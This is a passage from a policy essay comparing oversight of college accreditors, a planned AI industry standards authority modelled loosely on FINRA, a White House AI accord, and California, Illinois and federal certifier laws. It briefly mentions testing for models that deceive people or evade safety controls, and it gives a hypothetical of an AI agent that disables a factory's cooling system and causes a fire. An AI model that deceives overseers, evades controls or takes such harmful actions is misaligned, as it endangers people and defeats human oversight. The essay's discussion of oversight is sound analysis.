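The rule also makes it easier to become a recognised accreditor. Previously, a new accreditor needed two years of accrediting decisions before it could apply for recognition. Now it can apply once it has standards, procedures and one applicant, though it must accredit at least one college or programme before it gains recognition. It will lose recognition if no college or programme relies on its accreditation for federal eligibility two years later, according to Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control*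 (2026).

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had already pushed for a new accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education, after his state's public universities clashed with their old accreditor over diversity policies. University systems in five other states said they would also join the commission. It approved its first institution, Florida Polytechnic University, in October 2026, according to *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution* (Blake, 2026).

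Nicholas Kent, the under secretary who decides recognition cases, says accreditors have acted as "a cartel" and that competition will make them serve students better. His argument has some merit. Blake (2026) reports in *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* that policy experts largely agree trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors, which makes courses longer and more expensive. That resembles the capture Stigler described, in which a profession uses regulation to limit entry.

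Bob Shireman, an education official under Obama, replies that colleges will respond to criticism by switching accreditors. The attorneys general of 23 states warned of a "race to the bottom", according to Duane Morris' *Coalition of 23 State Attorneys General Opposes Proposed Federal Higher Education Accreditation* (2026). The Gujarat trial supports their concern, because auditors there reported more honestly when factories could not choose them. Competition may reduce accreditors' fees, but it also gives them another reason to please colleges.

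### Has recognition become a political tool?

The most disputed part of the rule requires accreditors to consider a college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity. It also stops them from enforcing diversity, equity and inclusion requirements that the administration considers illegal. Critics fear that the Department could threaten an accreditor's recognition to change what a college teaches. Beth Akers of the conservative American Enterprise Institute supports much of the overhaul but is uncomfortable with officials judging whether colleges teach ideology appropriately.

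The Department replies that the rule gives it no authority to police speech. Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* reports that an accreditor will not fail solely because it lacks a formal policy on intellectual diversity. Supporters add that accreditors brought politics into the system first. DeSantis complained that they had demanded diversity programmes at Florida's public universities, against the wishes of the state's elected government.

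Much depends on how officials interpret a vague criterion. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Secret Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July*, Antoinette Flores of CHEA said some accreditors were "kind of guessing in the dark" about what the Department expects. An accreditor that fears losing recognition may pressure colleges even if no official tells it to.

The American Bar Association (ABA) case shows how hard it can be to separate politics from legitimate oversight. In his 2025 order, Trump told the Secretary to examine whether to end recognition of the ABA council that accredits law schools, and attacked the council's diversity standard. In August 2026 Department staff recommended withdrawal, finding that the council failed more than two dozen criteria. They said the council was too slow to suspend the diversity standard after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious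 admissions, and not independent enough of the ABA.

The council's independence from the ABA is a real question, because a section of the ABA elects the council's members and the council must send proposed changes in its standards to the ABA's House of Delegates. But the council has the final say, and it repealed the diversity standard after the delegates voted to keep it. Daniel Thies, the council's former chair, said Trump's order suggested that the outcome "may be preordained", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Federal advisory panel dodges decision on ABA's accreditation arm*.

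The administration and Republican congressional leaders had appointed most of NACIQI's members, but the committee split 8–8 in two votes on what to do, so it was evidently not just approving what the administration wanted. At the same meeting, however, it voted 7–4 to suspend recognition of the American Psychological Association's accreditor, although the Department had recommended renewal. *Accreditation Panel Recommends Suspending APA, Punts on ABA* (Moody, 2026) reports that public speakers had accused the accreditor of ignoring antisemitism in psychology programmes, and that some committee members objected to what those programmes taught about colonialism and gender. The accreditor's head said some of the complaints concerned the wider association, over which the accreditor had no authority, and promised to review those about the programmes it accredits.

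Recognition has become partly a tool for other political aims. Trump announced this aim as a candidate, and his 2025 order singled out the law-school council more than a year before Department staff recommended ending its recognition. But the Department still does the ordinary work of recognition. It penalised NACCAS mainly because schools concealed their probation or loss of accreditation from applicants, which would justify action under any government.

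Kent has until 23 December 2026 to decide the ABA case. Only five of the nearly 200 law schools the council accredits need its approval for federal student aid, but military veterans can use their education benefits only at law schools with a federally recognised accreditor. According to *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026), the council is the only such accreditor, so withdrawal would leave veterans with no eligible law school.

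## The planned industry standards authority for frontier AI and its financial model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body to test the most powerful AI models before their release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulator for American stockbrokers that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar body that nobody would supervise.

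### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the body to write tests for "frontier" models, those that score above set thresholds on a group of benchmarks. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safety controls.

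At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists shows why secrecy matters.

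The industry would provide most of the money, because testing requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis does not say who would appoint them.

He expects companies to join partly because being tested would show that they are important. Leveson expected little from a similar quality mark for newspapers. The prestige may matter more in AI, where companies compete to be seen at the frontier, but it would not keep a company in the scheme after a bad result.

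Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### From a federal body to a private one

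Hassabis wanted the body to open before the end of 2026 and described his talks with the Trump administration as very positive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Treasury favoured a version that would report to one of its officials. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The White House had told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

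Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI then confirmed it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

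The original report describes SAFA only as a plan, though some online summaries say it has already launched. OpenAI has confirmed only that the companies are working together. By early December, no founding document, board or chief executive was publicly known.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of SAFA's intended work. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. It would also set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and companies. Those auditors would be certifiers, so SAFA would oversee them as well as being a self-regulator for AI developers.

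Members of the working group disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some think the center has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If SAFA does no testing, it will depend on what auditors and companies tell it.

The candidates the group has considered for chief executive include Sriram Krishnan, until recently a senior White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Its shortlist for chair included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. One possible scientific adviser is Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's unit and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The British press Charter would keep a serving editor off a regulator's board because of a similar tie to the industry, although an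 adviser has less power than a board member.

These are prominent people with reputations to lose, and some might stand up to the companies. But the companies are choosing them, whereas under the British press criteria a mostly independent panel would make the appointments.

Nobody has published a budget or a list of penalties for SAFA. If three companies funded it equally and one left, it would lose a third of its income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but only a government can impose one.

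### What sits above FINRA

According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities and resolves disputes. More than 3,000 firms pay fees to FINRA. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong, so a firm cannot avoid FINRA's inspections or fees without leaving the business.

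The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Suppose FINRA bars a broker for trading in a client's account without permission. The rule the broker broke took effect only after FINRA submitted it to the SEC, which normally asks for public comment. The broker can appeal to a panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. SEC inspectors can also read FINRA's files to see whether it treats other brokers the same way.

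If FINRA neglected its duties, the SEC could censure it, restrict its activities or remove its officers. The SEC could also act against brokers directly, because it has power over the firms as well as their self-regulator, as the Australian corporate regulator does.

Supervision also makes FINRA's harshest penalty, expulsion, lawful. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without prior government review. The later stage of Hassabis's plan would give his body a similar power, since a model that failed its tests could not be sold in the United States. That stage would therefore probably need both a law and a government overseer, and SAFA has neither.

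### Why Nasdaq's dealers avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated stock dealers under SEC oversight and also owned Nasdaq, the market where they traded.

A Nasdaq dealer offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher price, keeping the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, and a dealer who wanted more business could undercut the others by an eighth.

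William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Quotes for comparable shares on the New York and American stock exchanges were spread across the full range of eighths.

If every dealer quotes only in even eighths, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes would lose at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the spread were a single eighth. Christie and Schultz found that trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, and they asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

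Some economists instead attributed the wide spreads to how brokers routed orders. Many brokers sent their orders to a favoured dealer whatever price it was quoting, so a dealer who narrowed the spread might gain little business. But when newspapers reported the study in late May 1994, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft immediately began to use odd eighths. Christie and Schultz showed in a second paper, with Jeffrey Harris, that spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Brokers' routing habits don't change that fast, though innocent dealers might also have altered their quotes to escape bad publicity.

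The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 dealer firms and settled it in July 1996. The next month the SEC published a report on the NASD, based partly on recordings of traders' telephone calls. Dealers had harassed colleagues who narrowed the spread, and the NASD had failed to act on signs of the problem. It had been lax when dealers reported trades late or refused to honour their own quotes, but had vigorously pursued small firms whose rapid trading through an automatic system cost the dealers money. The dealers' influence had made the NASD lenient with them and strict with their rivals, which are the two kinds of capture that Stigler's critics distinguish.

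The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings but agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. By then the NASD had begun to separate its regulatory arm from the Nasdaq market, as advised by a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. People from outside the industry took at least half the seats on its boards. The NASD later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

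No earlier case offers better evidence than the NASD's that an overseer can reform a powerful self-regulator without replacing it. The SEC could demand recordings and impose penalties, whereas the Public Oversight Board could only ask American auditors for documents. But the SEC had supervised the NASD for more than fifty years when two academics noticed that odd-eighth quotes were missing. They could do this because dealers' quotes were on record for anyone to examine. Much of what AI companies learn from testing their models is private, so an outside researcher would have far less to study.

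In 2010 Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report regularly on the SEC's oversight of FINRA. In 2012 the GAO found that the SEC regularly inspected some of FINRA's main programmes but had given little or no attention to its governance and executive pay. SEC officials said they had concentrated on the work that affected investors most. That is a reasonable way to use a limited number of inspectors, but weak governance had let dealers steer the NASD.

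By 2018 the SEC was inspecting FINRA's governance, and the GAO found that the SEC followed its own guidance in doing so. The GAO was checking procedure, so its finding could not show whether FINRA had become more independent. In 2021 the GAO still thought the SEC could do more to achieve its goals for overseeing FINRA.

### The AI plan against its model

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with what is known of SAFA.

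| Power or safeguard | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel firms to take part | Yes, by federal law | Not at first; later a US release would need a pass | No |
| Set standards | Yes, for brokers' conduct | Yes, for testing models | Yes, for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Examine firms or models | Yes, with its own inspectors | Yes, with federal agencies | Undecided |
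| Punish | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Nothing set out |
| Income | Mainly compulsory fees | Mostly from industry | No details published |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority | Unknown |
| Who approves its rules | SEC | A federal overseer, not yet named | Nobody |
| Who inspects it | SEC | A federal overseer, not yet named | Nobody |
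| Who hears appeals | SEC, then the courts | Not set out | Not set out |

Like FINRA, SAFA would rely on the industry for standards and probably for money, but membership would be voluntary and no body would perform the SEC's role. Its structure would be closer to that of the unrecognised IPSO than to FINRA's.

The NASD was captured even though the SEC supervised it, and the SEC eventually corrected the problem. The planned authority would have no such supervisor. The companies could answer that a new body with a handful of members does not need the system FINRA uses to police thousands, and some of their representatives still hope for a link with the government later.

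### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

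Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and ensure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

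Each company chooses its own auditor, and nobody supervises the auditors. The accord contains no rules on their qualifications, independence or methods and does not require anyone to publish their findings, as the National Law Review points out. A company could therefore replace a strict auditor with a lenient one after a bad report, and the public might never see either report.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it spares the industry a government licensing system. Without licensing, new kinds of testing firm could start up quickly, which is useful in a field this young. But factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false results, even though that system had more safeguards than the accord.

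Cato also suggests that the accord has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, could act against a company that broke a public promise. The FTC might catch a company that hired no auditor, but a company that hired a lenient one would have kept its promise. Cato itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust".

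On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. They may therefore choose their auditors a month before they settle the standards the auditors will check, and before SAFA has decided who is qualified to audit. If SAFA later sets demanding qualifications, its founders may have to dismiss auditors they have just hired.

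### The case for starting without the government

Supporters of an industry body argue that it could start in months. Congress may take years, and the White House has shown little interest in a regulator. Krishnan told the *Financial Times* that AI would have no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Some senators want an agency that could block a release, but the administration could not agree even on its own draft order. If the realistic alternative to SAFA is no common standard, even a weak standard might prevent some harm.

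Another reason is expertise. The companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and they can afford the computing power to test them. SAFA could also update its tests every few months, as Hassabis suggests, which would be difficult through legislation. This argument is strong for writing tests but weaker for deciding whether a company has passed, which also requires independence.

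A private body might also be less exposed to political pressure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models days after their launch, and the company had to disable both worldwide for about two weeks. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's scheme would replace such improvised orders with a published protocol, although the government could still act outside it.

The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since a Supreme Court ruling in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. The repeated dismissals at the American audit regulator and the changing treatment of college accreditors give his argument some support. His worry also applies to a body modelled on FINRA, because one of these agencies would supervise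 it.

Gadinis wants an independent body to write standards and a corps of auditors to check that companies follow them. His example is the committee that the accounting profession set up in London in 1973 to write international accounting standards. He says it operated like a club for its first 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time, salaried members who had given up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over appointments but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

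This design is attractive because it lets public authorities control who sits on the body without letting them write the rules. But the club reformed because it wanted something the SEC could refuse. No authority currently has anything it could refuse SAFA, so SAFA's founders have no comparable reason to give up control.

### Cartels, moats and missing laws

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He warned that doing both could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's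 *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, and Hassabis's plan would exempt companies below the frontier. But a company approaching the threshold would face tests that its rivals had helped design. Stigler would have expected incumbents to want such tests, and the NASD's pursuit of small trading firms shows that a self-regulator can use its powers against newcomers.

Hassabis suggests that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. This might be where the body would do the most good, but it is also where the antitrust problem is hardest. In any other industry, an agreement between competitors to delay new products would look like collusion, so somebody independent would have to judge whether safety justified the delay.

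Supervision has helped with antitrust problems before. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not stop the New York Stock Exchange from fixing brokers' commissions, because the SEC had power over them. That same year the SEC ended the fixed rates. An overseer for SAFA could protect honest cooperation and stop it if it became an excuse to limit competition. Without an overseer, the companies must either win an antitrust waiver from a sceptical government or avoid the most useful kinds of coordination.

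A voluntary body also loses access to a company's models as soon as the company changes its mind. In September Anthropic, one of SAFA's three founders, decided not to submit a model called Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, after giving the institute such access for two years. Musk has suggested that competitors test one another's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to do so. Such tests would carry the same risk as the American accounting firms' peer reviews, that large rivals go easy on one another.

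Other critics fear that self-regulation will replace legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that international banking and anti-money-laundering standards worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. He thinks a process confined to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

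That fear has precedents in the Public Oversight Board, which American accountants created as an alternative to a law, and the Press Complaints Commission. No one can know what lawmakers would have done without them. The White House accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but sets no date. California has already passed its own law on AI safety frameworks.

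## Laws that designate certifiers for AI developers

The AI companies' planned standards authority would decide who is qualified to audit its own founders. Some American states and members of Congress would instead have a government agency approve the private certifiers that examine AI developers, with the power to remove them. California enacted its version, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, but the law doesn't require developers to hire a certifier.

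### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call the idea behind these plans "regulatory markets". The government chooses the result it wants, such as a limit on some risk, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company must buy oversight from one of them but can choose which. The private regulators write the detailed rules and compete for clients. The government judges them by results and can revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients turn out to be unsafe.

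The main argument for these laws is expertise, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Proponents say that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that any rules they write soon become outdated. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep their standards current.

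Competition could also push private regulators to be lenient, since companies can shop around. The licence is supposed to prevent this, so the scheme depends on how well the government can measure results. That is feasible for common accidents but very hard for rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator leaves each of its five clients with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster every year, and a careless one leaves each of its five with a 3 per cent chance. After five years, the careless regulator would still have a 47 per cent chance of having had no disasters, compared with 78 per cent for the careful one. The government would have to judge them on something it could observe sooner, such as the quality of their tests, and would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

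In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that turned his proposal into model legislation and later sponsored SB 813.

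Hadfield's plan would require companies to buy oversight, while Ball's would offer legal protection to companies that chose to buy it. SB 813 originally offered that protection, but the version that became law includes neither the protection nor a requirement to buy oversight.

### What SB 813 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls a certifier an "independent verification organization". It makes the Government Operations Agency, the part of the state government that includes the Department of Technology, responsible for designating certifiers. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing a certifier.

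An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether a certifier can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. A certifier is independent if it doesn't rely on the company for its operations or management and the company can't control its conclusions. The certifier may charge the company a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

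The procedures for removal must take account of six kinds of failure:

- not following appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the certifier's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

This is a sensible list, but the agency will have trouble discovering most of these failures. Each certifier must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report that summarises its methods and describes any changes to its governance, funding or application, but the report doesn't have to include what the certifier found at any company. A certifier could pass every developer it examined for five years without the agency learning of it from these reports. The certifier may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive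 details, though it must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

SB 813 does not expressly let the agency read a certifier's files on a developer or repeat the certifier's tests. But the agency writes the criteria for designation, so it could try to require access to those files. Its working groups on standards and criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers will bring knowledge the agency needs, but they will also help shape the rules for the certifiers that assess their employers.

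The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. A developer can release a model in California without hiring a certifier or undergoing an audit.

The only legal benefit SB 813 offers is small. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies whether or not a designated certifier did the audit, so designation adds no legal weight. It also applies to unfavorable audits, which a claimant could use against the developer, so a company that expects a critical report has a reason not to order an audit.

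### How the reward shrank

SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), but its sponsors replaced the contents with a scheme close to Ball's. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have withdrawn the certificate from any model that no longer met the body's requirements. To be designated, a body would have needed a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act outside human control.

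The legal value of a certificate fell as the bill changed. For example, a factory owner might sue an AI agent's developer after the agent disables the factory's cooling system and a fire breaks out. In the first AI version, the certificate was an affirmative defence, so the developer could have escaped liability by showing that the model had one when the fire happened. In the next version, the certificate created a rebuttable presumption, so the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the owner proved otherwise. The enacted law has no certificate, and the court can decide how much weight to give an audit.

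Each change made developers less likely to take part, but also limited the damage that a lenient certifier could do. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, a worthless certificate leaves victims worse off than no certificate. Legislators may have been right to refuse such a large reward before anybody knew whether certifiers would do their job well, but they did not find another way to get developers to join.

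The bill also no longer includes a standards commission. The July 2026 version would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would have been an academic, an accountant, representatives of civil society and workers, and the attorney general or a delegate.

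The commission would have written a set of minimum standards for meeting the requirements of state law and a set of advanced standards for going substantially further. Certifiers would have specialised in the advanced standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this approach because a standing body could update its standards without a new law.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This objection was reasonable, though the committee suggested that working groups could supply the missing expertise. The Chamber also complained that the bill did not make clear whether the commission would have to consult the public before adopting a standard, as state agencies normally do. TechNet, a technology trade group, feared conflicting state rules.

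The final bill dropped the commission and both sets of standards. As an existing agency, the Government Operations Agency can start work faster than a new body and may find it easier to hire staff. But it answers to the governor, whereas the commission's members would have served four-year terms, and a late amendment let the Legislature's leaders appoint two of them. The advocacy group Encode had requested that amendment so that no single branch of government would dominate the commission.

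The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 31 to 7 and the final version 37 to 0. Concessions had made the bill easier to support, but AI hacking incidents over the summer had also alarmed the public by then, so the vote doesn't show how much the concessions mattered.

### A register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It regulates AI auditors more widely, including those that never apply to become designated certifiers. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register run by the Government Operations Agency before offering or carrying out a "covered" audit, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

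Joining the register is easy. An auditor pays a fee, gives its business details, lists the laws it audits against and any certifications it holds, and submits its standard procedures. The law sets no entrance exam. It imposes duties on auditors once they register:

- an auditor must not have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although its fee doesn't count as one;
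- it must not audit systems or controls that it helped to design or run;
- it must not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months;
- it must keep its evidence for ten years.

The auditor must also give the company a signed report that lists the deficiencies found, describes whether the company followed its own safety protocols, if those are within the audit's scope, and discloses any evidence the auditor could not get. This last requirement is valuable because a company can make an audit look thorough while withholding the most important records. But the law doesn't require anyone to send the report to the agency or publish it.

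Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate after it receives a report that an auditor has broken the rules, but it has no express power to open an investigation without one. The British Press Complaints Commission also depended on complaints. Members of the public will seldom know that an audit was lenient, and the developer that benefited has no reason to complain. One advantage of California's system over the Commission's is that an auditor's employees can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the auditor may not stop them or retaliate.

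An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as that work ends. One of the people who leaked inspection lists to KPMG had been hoping for a job there. But AI specialists are scarce, and some would refuse to audit if a longer ban kept them from jobs at the leading companies.

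Licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence rules if they follow those of their own profession, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which created the self-regulator for auditors in 1977. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its usual procedures. Unlike AI testing firms, accountants have decades of experience with independence rules. But the arrangement splits oversight between two bodies, and the board has no particular expertise in AI.

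The agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors joined and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An accounting firm could afford that more easily than a small non-profit.

In 2025 a "covered audit" meant one that state law required, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The term now means any audit, even a voluntary one, of the internal controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework, since California law requires large developers to have one and comply with it. A laboratory test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon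 might not count.

As of July 2026, California had not enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts. The 2025 law on safety frameworks, SB 53, lost its audit requirement before it passed. Business groups argued that the auditing profession barely existed and had no agreed standards. The committee inferred from this that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors, which is a good argument for SB 813 and AB 1405 as a first step. But few capable firms may enter the market unless someone has to buy their services.

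### Connecticut, Illinois and Congress

In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five certifiers. AI Frontiers reports that their certificates will help companies in court but will not completely shield them from liability. This is a larger reward than California's, and a pilot limits the damage if certifiers prove too lenient. With at most five certifiers, however, the department may find it hard to remove one that several companies rely on.

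The Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, that requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must assess the company's internal controls, explain any material departures from the law, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

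The Illinois system therefore has the demand for audits that California lacks, but little control over who does them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no state licence for auditors in its summary of the bill. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but business groups in California had complained that such standards hardly exist for AI.

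In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to hire a licensed certifier twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The certifier would have checked whether the company obeyed the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. A Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which shares its name with the Commerce Department's existing testing unit, would have licensed the certifiers and received their findings.

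If a certifier found that a developer had skipped tests it had promised in its framework, the certifier would report this to the centre, which could refer the case to the attorney general. If the centre learned that the certifier had hidden the problem, it could suspend or revoke the certifier's licence. A recognition panel in the strict sense could act against the certifier in this way, but could not refer the developer's case. The centre would also evaluate AI systems itself, so it could notice problems a certifier had missed.

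The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July. Like the draft, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. An opinion piece in Fortune supports the bill by noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But public companies do choose and pay their auditors, as Enron did.

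The table compares what each overseer can do. The entries for Illinois and the federal draft follow the California committee's summaries.

| Law or draft | What the overseer may see | What it may re-examine | What becomes public | What it may withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Applications and annual reports on methods, governance and funding | No express power | Requirements and criteria for certifiers | Designation |
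| California AB 1405 | Registration details; other information when investigating a reported violation | An auditor's conduct, after a report | Registration details | Registration, after notice and a chance to put things right |
| Illinois SB 315 | Full audit reports | None listed | The developer's summary of the findings | None listed |
| Federal draft | Results of all audits | AI systems, through its own evaluations | Combined findings from all audits | A certifier's licence |

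Neither California law gives the overseer a routine view of audit findings. Illinois officials will see the findings, but auditors there hold no licence that officials could withdraw for poor work. Only the federal draft would have let one body both see findings routinely and withdraw licences, and Congress has not passed it or its successor.

### Who hires the certifier

The Institute for Law & AI objects that, under these plans, developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers, which would give the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The experiment in Gujarat supports this objection, since auditors there reported far more honestly when factories stopped choosing and paying them.

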